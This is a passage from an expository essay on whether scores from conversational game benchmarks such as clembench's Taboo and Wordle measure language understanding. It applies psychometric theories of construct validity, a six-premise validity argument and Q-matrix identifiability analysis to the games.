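# What a Game Score Shows About Language Understanding: Construct Validity in Game-Based Benchmarks

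## Testing language understanding with games

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare computer models. Most benchmarks for large language models (programs such as GPT and Claude, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it) consist of questions with known answers. Since 2023, several research groups have instead had models play conversational games such as Taboo or Wordle, and have interpreted the scores as evidence of the models' ability to use and understand language. That interpretation needs to be justified, which is a matter of what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support treating a test score as a measure of an ability that nobody can observe directly.

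### Question sets and what they leave out

Schlangen (2023), in *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding*, illustrates the older method with an example from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. One passage is about Barq's, an American root beer bottled by the Coca-Cola Company. The question is "is barq's root beer a pepsi product", and a model gets the point if it outputs the stored answer, "no".

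Such items are used mainly because answering questions about a text seems to require understanding. But this item also tests general knowledge, because the passage never mentions Pepsi and a reader must already know that Coca-Cola and Pepsi are competitors. Schlangen cites earlier critics who objected to question sets for this reason. Machine-learning methods are also very good at picking up any regularity in a dataset that predicts the right answer, even one unrelated to understanding.

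Schlangen's main objection, which goes beyond flaws in particular items, is that the same language exam result supports a weaker conclusion about a computer program than about a person. Examiners can assume that a human candidate talks to people all day. Schlangen illustrates this everyday competence with a candidate who finishes the exam, walks out, sees a friend and says only "next time", to which the friend replies "drinks?". The exam measures a specialised skill on top of that competence, which a program does not bring to the exam.

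He shows what the everyday part involves with a second story, about a person and a household robot assembling flat-packed furniture. The robot, sent to fetch a box cutter from a drawer, calls back from the next room to ask which drawer. When the person picks up a screw and wonders whether it is the right type, the robot says "no, the other one", which is not a full sentence and makes sense only to someone who can see the screws. "Can you pass me the torx?" has the form of a question, but the listener shows understanding by handing over the tool. All these turns help get the furniture built, and each depends on what came before. In a dataset like BoolQ, the items are independent, and a model's answers don't change what comes next.

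Schlangen thinks that building a larger dataset from recordings of such conversations would not solve the problem, because a recording preserves only one path through a conversation in which many other moves would have worked as well. He claims that question sets measure one part of language understanding and that tests of language in use have to complement them.

### Dialogue games

The furniture scene would make a poor test because the robot would need hands and eyes as well as language, and a failure could come from any of them. Schlangen therefore proposed a simpler substitute called the dialogue game. This is a constructed activity with a clear beginning and end, in which players try to reach a goal fixed in advance, mainly by producing and understanding language. The designer decides what the players see and need to know, which gives some control over the kind of general knowledge that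 the root-beer question mixed with language understanding.

The definition is broad enough to cover booking a train ticket, as Schlangen notes, but it excludes much of what is now called game-based testing. In February 2026, Game Arena, a public platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle on which models compete at games such as chess, added Werewolf and poker (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Of these three games, only Werewolf, in which players try to raise or dispel suspicion by talking, is a dialogue game in Schlangen's sense, since the moves in chess and poker are not linguistic.

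Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023) turned the proposal into a working benchmark, *clembench*. Their group at the University of Potsdam, which includes Schlangen, has maintained it since. The benchmark's central program, the Game Master, prompts the players, checks their moves against the rules and passes the moves on.

### An episode of Taboo

In Taboo, one player describes a word without using it or a few closely related words, and the other player tries to guess it. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) includes the opening of an episode in which Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, played both sides. The target was "ugly", and the forbidden words were "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive".

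The Game Master first sends the describer a message that explains the game, gives the target and the forbidden words, and asks for a brief reply beginning with "CLUE:". The describer answers, "CLUE: Something that is not pleasing to the eye, often making a bad impression." The Game Master checks the form of the reply and looks for forbidden words. It finds no violations, so it opens a separate conversation with the guesser. This message explains the game from the guesser's side, asks for a single word after "GUESS:", and passes on the clue. The guesser answers "eyesore". That is not the target, so the Game Master reports the guess to the describer and asks for another clue.

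The printed excerpt stops there. Schlangen and colleagues also made up a version in which two people play the same card. The describer goes on to explain that the word is about "the quality of a person or thing", not a nuisance, and the partner correctly guesses "ugly". In clembench, the guesser gets three tries and a win earns 100 points divided by the number of tries, so this win on the second try would earn 50.

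The first clue contains "pleasing", which is part of the forbidden word "displeasing". The game's full instructions also forbid parts and variants of the forbidden words, so a strict human judge might have rejected the clue, but the program accepted it. In other cases the program is stricter than any human would be. Chalamalasetti and colleagues show an episode that ended because the describer had left out the label "CLUE:". They concede that the checking is rather strict, but prefer it to a program that would have to interpret what a player meant.

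A game consists of its rules, the prompts that explain them and the Game Master's logic. An instance is one specific case of the game, such as "Ugly" with its three forbidden words, and an episode is one playing of an instance. The developers call it self-play when the same model takes every role, as Llama did here. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* that the players in a two-player game never communicate directly. Each role has its own prompt and its own record of the conversation, so the guesser cannot look up the answer in the describer's instructions, even though both are the same model. Schlangen had considered play with human partners the most informative kind of test, but self-play needs no people, so a new model can go through the whole benchmark automatically.

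### The first five games

Besides Taboo, the 2023 version of clembench had four games, one of them in several variants.

In Wordle, a player has six attempts to guess a hidden five-letter word and gets feedback on every letter. If the word is APPLE and the guess is ALONE, the player learns that A and E are in the right place, that L belongs somewhere else, and that O and N do not occur. One variant adds a verbal clue at the start ("pack of lions" for PRIDE). Another also adds a second player, a critic who comments on each guess before it counts. Players score higher if they find the word in fewer guesses.

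In the drawing game, one player sees a small grid of characters and tells a partner, who starts with an empty grid, how to reproduce it. The score is 100 if the partner fills all the right cells and no others, and 0 if none are right. In the reference game, both players see the same three grids of a similar kind, possibly in a different order, and one describes a particular grid so that the other can pick it out. The result is either success or failure, and random guessing would succeed a third of the time.

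Private/shared differs from the other games. The model plays a customer who answers a travel agent's questions about a trip: which class, which means of transport, where to. Between these questions, the Game Master privately asks the model what the travel agent knows so far, for instance whether the agent knows the place of departure. The agent can know only what the customer has already mentioned. The score combines the accuracy of the model's answers about the trip with the accuracy of its private answers, which is corrected for chance.

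### Playing at all and playing well

clembench records two things about every game. The percentage played is the share of episodes that a model finishes without the Game Master stopping it for breaking the rules of form or play. The quality score, from 0 to 100, says how well it did in the episodes it finished. The developers multiply the averages of the two into a single figure, the clemscore.

The 2023 results show why completion and quality should be scored separately. In Taboo, OpenAI's GPT-3 finished 29% of its episodes and its successor GPT-3.5 finished 69%, but their quality scores on finished episodes were about the same, at 76 and 72. The newer model was better at following the rules, but there is no sign that it was better at describing or guessing words. In Wordle, several models finished every episode because they could easily produce five-letter words in the right format, but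 even the best of them, GPT-4, had a quality score below 5 because it made so little use of the feedback.

Small models still fail like this. Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, describes a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that guesses "crane", is told that three of its letters are wrong, and guesses "crane" again in exactly the right form. After Li trained the model on successful episodes of many games, its clemscore on a development set rose from 13 to 44, but its Wordle quality stayed at zero.

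In Taboo, too, a model can follow the rules more often but communicate less well. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had small open models describe the words on 194 Italian Taboo cards. Google's Gemma 3 followed the rules on 91% of the cards when the prompt listed the forbidden words, but on only about 56% when the researchers left those words out and instead weakened the corresponding concepts inside the network. However, the second method's descriptions made the target word easier to guess. A judge model had the beginning of the word among its ten most likely answers in 21% of cases, against 11% for the first method. Part of that gap may simply be because a description that uses a forbidden word gives more away.

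### Games, question sets and user votes

Schlangen and colleagues compare games with two established ways of evaluating language models, fixed datasets with stored answers and user votes. On LM Arena, the best-known website for user votes, people type in whatever they like and choose the reply they prefer from different models. A fixed dataset lets the tester control what the test contains. User votes are closer to real use and involve interaction, but the tester doesn't control what people ask. In their view, games combine control with interaction.

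| | Fixed datasets | User votes | Dialogue games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the task | yes | no | yes |
| Replicable | yes | no | yes |
| Turns | one | one or more | one or more |
| Cost of a run | fixed | open-ended | fixed |
| Danger that test items leak into training data | high | low | low |
| Cost of new test items | high | open | low |

These are the developers' ratings of their own method, and two need qualifying. Replicability, for one, is a matter of degree. In the largest recent run, reported by Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) in *Language Equality has a Price*, nine models played 14 games in 30 languages. They played once per language, with settings that leave word choice partly to chance. Hakimov and colleagues therefore give no estimate of how much a second run would differ, and they warn against reading anything into small gaps in scores.

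Leakage is the other doubtful entry. New instances take little work to make, because nobody has to write model answers for them, and Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024), in *clembench-2024*, replaced the instances in all the games. For the 19 models that had played both versions, the old and new rankings agreed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean the same order). Beyer and colleagues concluded that they were testing the games and not the particular instances. But they had also corrected some of the parsing and scoring rules, so the figure reflects both changes. Hakimov and colleagues accept that models may have seen target words or transcripts of earlier episodes, but reply that a memorised Wordle word is no use to a model that cannot follow the game's procedure. That is true, but the models at the top of the table can follow it, and a memorised word would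 help them a great deal.

The top score has risen since the first version in 2023, when GPT-4 led with a clemscore of 59.5. In August 2026 Hakimov and colleagues reported 91.8 for GPT-5.4 in English and 84.4 for Claude Opus 4.8. The only human figure comes from Beyer and colleagues, who averaged 87 when they played four of the games themselves. The 2026 suite has 14 games, so we can't conclude from these scores that GPT-5.4 plays better than people do.

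The developers have described what the clemscore means in more than one way. *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, clembench's web page, calls it an indicator of how well a model follows detailed instructions and how well it can "simulate goal-directed conversational behaviour". Chalamalasetti and colleagues made a broader claim, that game play can distinguish between models "in terms of their language capabilities". Schlangen's proposal, which started this work, was about measuring language understanding. A score of 91.8 is better evidence that a model can follow instructions and simulate goal-directed conversation than that it understands language.

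## Construct validity and the argument from score to capability

Psychologists had to justify interpretations like this one long before language models existed. A test of anxiety or intelligence also produces a number, and researchers can't observe the trait directly to check that number against it. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, then explained its main innovation, the idea of construct validity.

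### Simpler kinds of validity

The simplest and weakest defence of a test is face validity, which means that the test looks as if it measures the right thing. Sometimes this is enough. Schlangen points out that counting the letter "o" in a text doesn't look like a test of understanding, while answering questions about the text does. He adds that intuition is soon not enough, for instance when a program answers some questions well and others bizarrely badly.

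Content validity requires the test items to be a systematic sample of everything the tester is interested in. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can spell the 2,000 words on a course list can test them on every fortieth word. This works because everyone accepts that the list is what the pupils had to learn.

Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the situations in which people ordinarily use the ability being tested. An exam with written questions about a passage has high ecological validity as a test of academic reading, because university students do similar work every week. It has low ecological validity as a test of conversation, because answering such questions is very different from chatting with a friend.

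To check criterion validity, the tester compares the scores with an independent measure that people already trust. Cronbach and Meehl mention a multiple-choice spelling test as a substitute for dictation. If the pupils who do well on one also do well on the other, the school can use the multiple-choice version, even though pupils don't have to spell the words themselves.

Taboo has high face validity, since describing a word to a partner plainly involves language. Its ecological validity is moderate, because people do explain words to each other, but rarely with a list of forbidden words and never with the label "CLUE:". Content validity can't yet be established, because nobody has a list of everything people do with language from which to draw a fair sample of games. Nor can criterion validity, because there is no trusted measure of a program's language understanding to compare the scores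 with. Cronbach and Meehl prescribed construct validation for this situation, in which testers accept no criterion or body of content as fully adequate.

### The network around a construct

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To explain what the attribute is, a researcher has to state the regularities in which it occurs. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of these regularities a nomological network. The regularities can connect constructs with each other, constructs with observable things, or observable things with each other. At least part of the network has to involve observations, because otherwise no result could count against it.

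Their main example is an imaginary test X. Its scores correlate at 0.50 (where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none) with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a claim that X predicts sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, others can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too.

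The anxiety and ambition interpretations of X predict different results. If X measures anxiety, it should also correlate with an established anxiety scale (0.68 in the example) and with friends' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45), and patients with an anxiety diagnosis should score higher than other people. If X measures ambition, it should correlate with career goals and social class, but in the example it doesn't. Together these results make anxiety the better interpretation, though no single one is conclusive.

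A failed prediction is hard to interpret because when two tests of the same supposed ability disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the theory of the ability. Cronbach and Meehl thought that people who mean different things by a word cannot rely on the same validation of a test. For example, some psychologists use "aggressiveness" only for open assault, while others include repressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in the wide sense is evidence against the test for anyone who uses the narrow one. The same problem can arise in tests of language understanding if researchers mean different things by "understanding".

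They did not think research had to wait for a precise definition, though. People first judged temperature by touch, and the mercury thermometer was initially credible because it roughly agreed with touch. It then proved more consistent than touch (samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading), and physicists eventually explained why it works. Today nobody would correct a thermometer reading by touch. A measure of language understanding could in principle develop the same way, starting from people's rough judgements and becoming more trustworthy than they are, but a new benchmark has no such record of regularities to support it.

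### Where later theorists disagree

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), kept the network but argued that validity is a judgement about how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores and the actions people base on it, not a property of the test itself. Scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting, so the judgement may have to change when these do. Messick treated content and criterion validity as kinds of evidence for construct validity. He also wanted testers to examine the mental processes a task engages, whether the scoring fits the structure of the ability, how far results generalise, and the social consequences of using the test.

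Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, made this more practical by asking anyone who proposes an interpretation to write out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the responses to the claim, and then check that the chain is complete and each link plausible. More ambitious claims need more support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to Kane's method, lists four typical inferences. Scoring turns an observation into a number, generalisation treats that number as typical of performance in the test setting, extrapolation extends it to performance in the real world, and a final inference leads to a decision.

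In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a much simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this definition, a thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it relates to other attributes.

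These theories lead to different conclusions if Taboo scores agree with every other measure of language understanding, but only because all of them rise with model size. Cronbach and Meehl would look for further tests on which size and understanding predict different results. Borsboom and colleagues would say the scores had never measured understanding, however well they agreed with the other measures. Kane would first ask what claim the scores were meant to support. Someone who only wants to pick the model most likely to do well on the next benchmark could use the scores as they are.

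*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the theories as guides to testing language models and sides with Cronbach and Meehl. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute such as reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. He thinks researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what a complex construct is. He also sees a practical advantage in nomological networks, because it is easy to give one model many more tests, while psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs.

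Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make the network more informative, however. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed a large sample of public leaderboard results. The usual statistical method for finding a few hidden abilities behind many scores produced one dominant factor, which appeared to be a stand-in for model size. If size raises nearly every score, then scores on nearly any two benchmarks will correlate, whatever the benchmarks measure.

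Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat the causal and argument-based theories as complementary, since the causal theory is about what validity is and the argument-based theory is about how to establish it. That seems right for benchmarks, because a developer can use Kane's method to set out an argument that has a causal claim among its premises.

### What the theories would demand of clembench

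Cronbach and Meehl would want researchers to predict in advance which other tests should rank the models as Taboo does and which should not. Schlangen takes up their idea of a network and offers a model of the abilities behind language use as his own. The model names the parts of the capability and connects them with features of games, but it contains few predictions about which scores should correlate, so the network is still incomplete.

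Borsboom and colleagues would want to know what happens inside the language models. If a good describer in Taboo keeps track of what its partner has understood so far, some state in the network should correspond to this, and tampering with that state should make the clues worse. Schlangen commits himself to part of this with the falsifiable claim that something like the components he names will be found in systems that understand language in use, though he takes no position on how engineers should build a system. Candussio and colleagues showed that such tampering is feasible by weakening concepts inside Gemma 3, although they targeted the forbidden words rather than the ability to describe.

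Messick's approach would require developers to repeat the validation as the test-takers change. An interpretation that was sound for the models of 2023 may not be for models that have trained on the games, as Li's did. Kane would first ask the developers to choose among their descriptions of what the clemscore means, because the broader ones need more evidence.

### How benchmarks usually make their case

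Few benchmarks get this much scrutiny. Kearns complains that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the capabilities themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough survey of current practice, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models.

The researchers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts reviewed the remaining 522 by hand and excluded another 77. For each benchmark, a reviewer recorded what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and the paper's claims.

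| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Chose at least some items because they were easy to obtain | 39% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a stored answer | 81% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| Presented evidence for construct validity | 53% |
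| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |

The high figure for definitions is less reassuring than it looks, since 48% of those definitions were contested. The 53% for construct validity is also generous, because Bean and colleagues counted cases in which authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The exact percentages also depend on who coded the papers. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached moderate agreement (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

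Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the phenomenon they are testing, measure only that phenomenon, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked test items, compare models with statistical methods, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's construct validity.

Two of Bean and colleagues' recommendations matter especially for games. The first is to measure only the phenomenon. They advise testing strict formats separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure at the task. clembench records rule-breaking separately, but it allowed no retry for the missing "CLUE:" label. The second is to analyse errors to find out why models fail. Cronbach and Meehl had made the same suggestion, using the example of a mathematics test. If students often get answers wrong because they misread the questions,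 a low score no longer means that they are bad at mathematics.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths word problems. They consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems. They are less satisfied with it as a measure of logical reasoning, because its developers say the problems require both reading comprehension and logic. The same difficulty arises when Taboo scores are interpreted as a measure of language understanding.

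Many benchmarks lack any argument about the construct they are meant to measure. According to Schlangen, language benchmarks have relied on the face validity of their tasks. Developers collect questions without defining "understanding". When models began to answer nearly everything correctly, developers assembled more and larger collections. This might help if many different tests gave consistent results, but it would still be unclear what those tests measure.

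Schlangen states what he thinks the capability consists of and derives the design of the games from that. He describes the result as "at least the beginnings of a validity argument". Having an argument doesn't make a benchmark valid, and Cronbach and Meehl warned that testers often pass off "a finespun network of rationalizations" as validation. But when the argument is explicit, readers can find the specific step that is wrong. With face validity, they can check little beyond whether other people share the impression.

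### The argument in six premises

Freiesleben and Zezulka give the general form of such arguments as M ∧ A → I, where a measurement M and additional assumptions A together imply the intended inference I. For example, M could be GPT-5.4's lead of about seven points over Claude Opus 4.8 on clembench. I would then be the claim that GPT-5.4 has more of what Schlangen calls situated language understanding, the ability to understand language as people use it in a shared situation, turn by turn and for a purpose.

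Neither Schlangen nor the developers of clembench wrote out the assumptions in between as a list. The following is a reconstruction, based on his proposal and on how the developers use the scores:

1. The capability has the parts that the model of it names.
2. A game's design settles which of these parts it calls on.
3. Playing well requires those parts, and playing badly shows that they are lacking.
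4. The score reflects how well the game was played.
5. A difference in score between two models reflects a difference in the capability.
6. What holds in the game also holds for language use outside it.

The inference needs all six premises. The first three connect the capability to game play, and the last three lead from a particular episode to a general claim about models.

If understanding language also depends on something that Schlangen's model of the capability leaves out, the games could measure every part the model names perfectly and still give a high score to a program that doesn't understand. Messick calls this kind of omission construct underrepresentation. Anyone who rejects Schlangen's model is in the same position as the psychologist with the other definition of aggressiveness, because the scores are evidence about something other than what they mean by understanding.

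If a game's design doesn't determine which parts the game depends on, testers can't know what they have tested. All 14 games in the current suite might depend on the same part. Designers do misjudge what a game requires. Schlangen recalls MeetUp, a game in which two players had to find each other in a virtual environment. His group designed it to make the players collaborate, but one player would often stop moving and only answer the other's questions.

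The third premise can fail in two ways. A model might win without the required parts, for instance because it has memorised the target words, or it might have the parts and lose because it left out a label. In either case, the score is no evidence of whether the model has the parts. Scores affected in these ways contain what Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance, differences that come from something other than the construct.

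Even if good play requires the capability, the score may not measure good play. Cronbach and Meehl describe tests of empathy in which a judge briefly observes someone and predicts that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis of the scoring showed that the results depended on how the judge perceived people in general, so they could not show skill at reading a particular person. clembench has smaller problems of this kind. If the guesser had got "ugly" from the first clue, the episode would have earned full points, even though that clue was doubtful because it contained "pleasing".

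The fifth premise is needed because two accurate scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the capability. The seven-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 might be luck, or one model might have had more practice at similar games. Coaching creates the second problem in school tests. Cronbach and Meehl cite Gulliksen, who argued that a test remains valid if coaching for it also improves pupils' schoolwork, but is a poor measure if coaching raises only the test score. Li's training more than tripled a small model's clemscore, but we can't tell from the clemscore alone whether the capability also improved.

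Without the sixth premise, GPT-5.4 might understand language better than Claude Opus 4.8 when it plays Taboo but no better when it helps someone assemble furniture. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar case in image recognition, ImageNet, a benchmark on which models sort images into fixed classes. Researchers have used it to track progress on image classification in general, which requires the further inference that results on ImageNet carry over to other sets of images.

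If one of the premises is false, GPT-5.4 may well still be the better model, but the scores would no longer be a good reason to think so. Small doubts also add up. If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be only about 53%. Narrower claims need fewer premises. To conclude that GPT-5.4 is better at these 14 games, a reader has to accept only that the scores reflect the quality of play and that the gap between them isn't luck.

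## Defining the capability and classifying the games

The first two premises concern the theory behind the games. Schlangen (2023), in *What A Situated Language-Using Agent Must be Able to Do*, analysed face-to-face conversation and listed what a participant must know and do. He then proposed dialogue games to test the items on that list. Premise 1 is that the list is a good account of situated language understanding. Premise 2 is that a game's design determines which items the game depends on.

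### Schlangen's model

The list consists of five bodies of knowledge, which Schlangen calls "models", and four processes. One of the models, the "language model", is the knowledge that connects forms with meanings, not a program such as GPT. An English speaker uses this knowledge to understand that "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" report different events.

Listeners use their knowledge of the world to fill in what the words leave out. In "I couldn't put the coat into the suitcase because it was too small", they take "it" to be the suitcase because they know how packing works.

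Knowledge of the situation covers the scene the speakers are in, the social occasion and any other scene they describe. Someone told to put a poster on the wall has to find the poster and the wall, and might notice a roll of tape nearby. A speaker might say they saw two people enter a room, "but when I followed, the room was empty". The "but" makes sense only to a listener who has imagined two people inside.

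Knowledge of the discourse is a record of what the speakers have said and how it fits together. If A asks whether John is coming to the party and B replies "No, he's busy", both "no" and "he" depend on A's question for their meaning. Knowledge of the agents is about what the people involved believe, want and intend. "It's late" can mean yes or no to an offer of coffee, depending on whether the speaker wants to stay awake.

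The four processes apply this knowledge and keep it up to date. In incremental processing, listeners interpret speech while they are still hearing it, which lets them nod or start speaking at the right moment. In conversational grounding, the participants establish what both sides have understood, as when a listener says "uh-huh" or the household robot asks which drawer to look in. Incremental learning happens when the robot hands over a tool, asks "That's a torx then?" and can use the word from then on. Multimodal grounding connects words with visible things and gestures such as pointing.

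Schlangen says understanding means building up, applying and maintaining the five bodies of knowledge through these processes, though not every remark involves all nine parts equally. He had already used the model to find gaps in existing tasks, including visual dialog, in which a program answers a series of questions about a picture. The program has to remember earlier questions and relate words to the picture. But because one side only asks and the other only answers, Schlangen thinks the program never has to model its partner or check that they understand each other.

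### What the design of a game changes

Schlangen's taxonomy sorts about twenty design features under three headings. The environment covers what the players talk about and how they perceive it, the setting covers how they can interact, and the game proper covers the goal, roles and rules. He argues that choices under each heading raise or lower the demand on particular parts of the model.

A game's environment affects what its players have to do. When the objects they describe are in front of them, players can build up their knowledge of the situation from what they see, whereas someone booking a train ticket has to rely on general knowledge of stations that neither speaker can see. Unfamiliar objects require more effort in conversational grounding, and a scene that changes while the players talk requires more updates than a static one.

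The main choice in the setting is whether players speak or type. Typed messages arrive complete, so players have less opportunity to process them incrementally, and they carry no tone of voice. Players who can't see each other have to put into words what they would otherwise convey with gestures. Players who know they are playing several rounds together can build shared habits, which is a form of incremental learning.

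Schlangen distinguishes six types of goal for the game itself: identifying an object (reference), exchanging information, constructing something, navigating, negotiating and teaching. Negotiation depends most on knowledge of the other agent, and teaching on incremental learning. Strict roles reduce the need for coordination. If one player only gives instructions and the other only follows them, neither has to keep a detailed picture of the other.

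Schlangen also ranks the options for most features by how much complexity they add. Speech ranks above typing, a changing environment above a static one, equal roles above divided ones, and free choice of words above a restricted one. Following instructions ranks above exchanging information, which ranks above reference. This gives only a partial order, because a spoken game about a still picture, for example, can't be ranked against a typed game about a moving one. Schlangen suggests starting with simple games and lifting one restriction after another, until the games approach something like the furniture scene. If two models do equally well at one game, the one that does better at a more complex game ranks higher.

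No experiment supports this order yet, and it doesn't predict which games are difficult. Wordle was GPT-4's worst game in 2023, though it should be near the bottom of the order because the player types single five-letter words and needs no partner. It was also the worst game for Beyer and colleagues when they played four of the games themselves. They scored 72 in Wordle, 80.5 in Taboo, 95 in the drawing game and 100 in the reference game, but the comparison is rough because the games use different scoring rules. Restricting the players' words makes Taboo harder.

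Schlangen could reply that his order ranks games by how much they involve language in use, and that Wordle is hard for other reasons, such as reasoning about letters. That is plausible, but if so, a low Wordle score is poor evidence of weak language understanding.

### The first games and the parts they depend on

Chalamalasetti and colleagues chose the first clembench games to cover the model broadly, and they say for each game which parts it challenges.

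| Game | Knowledge | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | language, world | none named |
| Wordle, with or without a clue | language, world | none named |
| Wordle with a clue and a critic | language, world | conversational grounding (rudimentary) |
| Drawing | situation | multimodal grounding (limited) |
| Reference | situation, world | multimodal grounding (limited) |
| Private/shared | agent | conversational grounding |
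| All games | discourse and agent (at least minimal) | none named |

The last row covers what playing any game requires. Earlier information limits later moves, so a player needs some record of the discourse. A player must also adopt the goal in the instructions as its own intention, which Chalamalasetti and colleagues count as a minimal agent model.

Incremental processing and incremental learning don't appear in the games' descriptions. The games consist of complete typed turns, so they can't test incremental processing in Schlangen's sense. Even a perfect clemscore on these games would therefore leave part of what he means by understanding untested.

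The gaps in the other rows are harder to interpret, because the table lists what the developers wanted each game to emphasise, and a game may well require more. Every game's rules are in English, so they all require knowledge of the language, but the developers mention it only for Taboo and Wordle. A Taboo player who hears "eyesore" has to work out how the partner understood the first clue, which seems to require more than a minimal agent model.

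Two years later, Schlangen and colleagues gave a different list for Taboo: understanding the rules, knowing the target concept well enough to describe it, avoiding certain words, decoding a clue and combining several clues. Combining clues presumably depends on knowledge of the discourse, but avoiding words has no obvious place among the nine parts. The two lists may be compatible. But under premise 2, the design determines what a game depends on, and here much depended on the designers' judgement.

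Beyer and colleagues criticise most rival game benchmarks for asserting that their games are challenging without working out which aspect of an ability each game targets. clembench does better by this standard, but for its validity they refer readers to the 2023 paper, which argues for the links in the table without testing them.

### Why the games can't separate some of the parts

Educational testers use a Q-matrix to work out what a set of test items can reveal. This table has a row for each item and a column for each ability, with a 1 where the item requires the ability and a 0 where it doesn't. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification* (Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying, 2013) studies such tables under the common DINA model, which assumes that, apart from slips and lucky guesses, people get an item right only if they have every ability it requires.

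Here is a Q-matrix for two of the games and three of the abilities, on the generous assumption that the developers' descriptions are complete:

| Game | Discourse | Agent | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private/shared | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A language model can have or lack each ability, so there are eight possible profiles. To find the expected result, write 1 for each ability the model has and 0 for each it lacks, then multiply the numbers for the abilities that the game requires. The product is 1, a win, only if no required ability is missing. The eight profiles lead to just three sets of results:

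| Profile | Private/shared | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | win | win |
| Discourse and agent, but not situation | win | loss |
| Any of the other six profiles | loss | loss |

These two games can show whether a model that keeps track of the discourse and the agents also keeps track of the situation. But a model loses both games if it lacks only agent knowledge, only discourse knowledge, or all three abilities. Adding Taboo, Wordle and the drawing game wouldn't distinguish these cases, because those games would also have a 1 in the discourse and agent columns. As long as every game requires both discourse and agent knowledge, a model with any of at least three-quarters of the possible profiles will lose every game.

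More episodes wouldn't help either. In the DINA model, a player with all the required abilities wins with probability 1 − s, where s is the chance of a slip, and any other player wins with probability g, the chance of a lucky guess. In the reference game, g is about one-third for all six profiles that lack a required ability, so we can't distinguish them by their win rates.

When results can't separate two profiles, the choice between them depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. Zhang and colleagues give this kind of table as one possible reason that analysts of a much-studied fraction subtraction test often credited people with most of the skills even when they got every item wrong.

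To separate all profiles under the DINA model, a test must include, for each ability, an item that requires only that ability. *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability* (2017) cites a further requirement for estimating how common each profile is, namely that at least three items involve each ability. That is easy to meet with dozens of instances per game. But dialogue games can't meet the first requirement, because any game that tests knowledge of the discourse also requires knowledge of the language.

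Real abilities come in degrees, which gives the developers a partial defence. Private/shared depends more on agent knowledge than Wordle does, so a model that did well at everything except private/shared might be weak at modelling its partner. But trouble with the format could also explain that result. In 2023, most of the private/shared episodes that ended early did so because the model used the wrong label for the person it was addressing.

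A cleaner comparison would change one feature of one game at a time, and the taxonomy is a good guide to which features to change. For example, the Wordle variants with a clue differ only in whether they include a critic. GPT-4's quality score was about 50 with or without the critic, while GPT-3.5's fell from 29 to 13 with it. The developers added the critic to bring in conversational grounding, but a player can ignore the critic's comments, so the game allows players to use this ability without requiring it for winning.

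### Other ways to divide the ability

The columns of a Q-matrix are assumptions. Schlangen drew his from existing research on language and conversation and did not test whether the nine parts are distinct.

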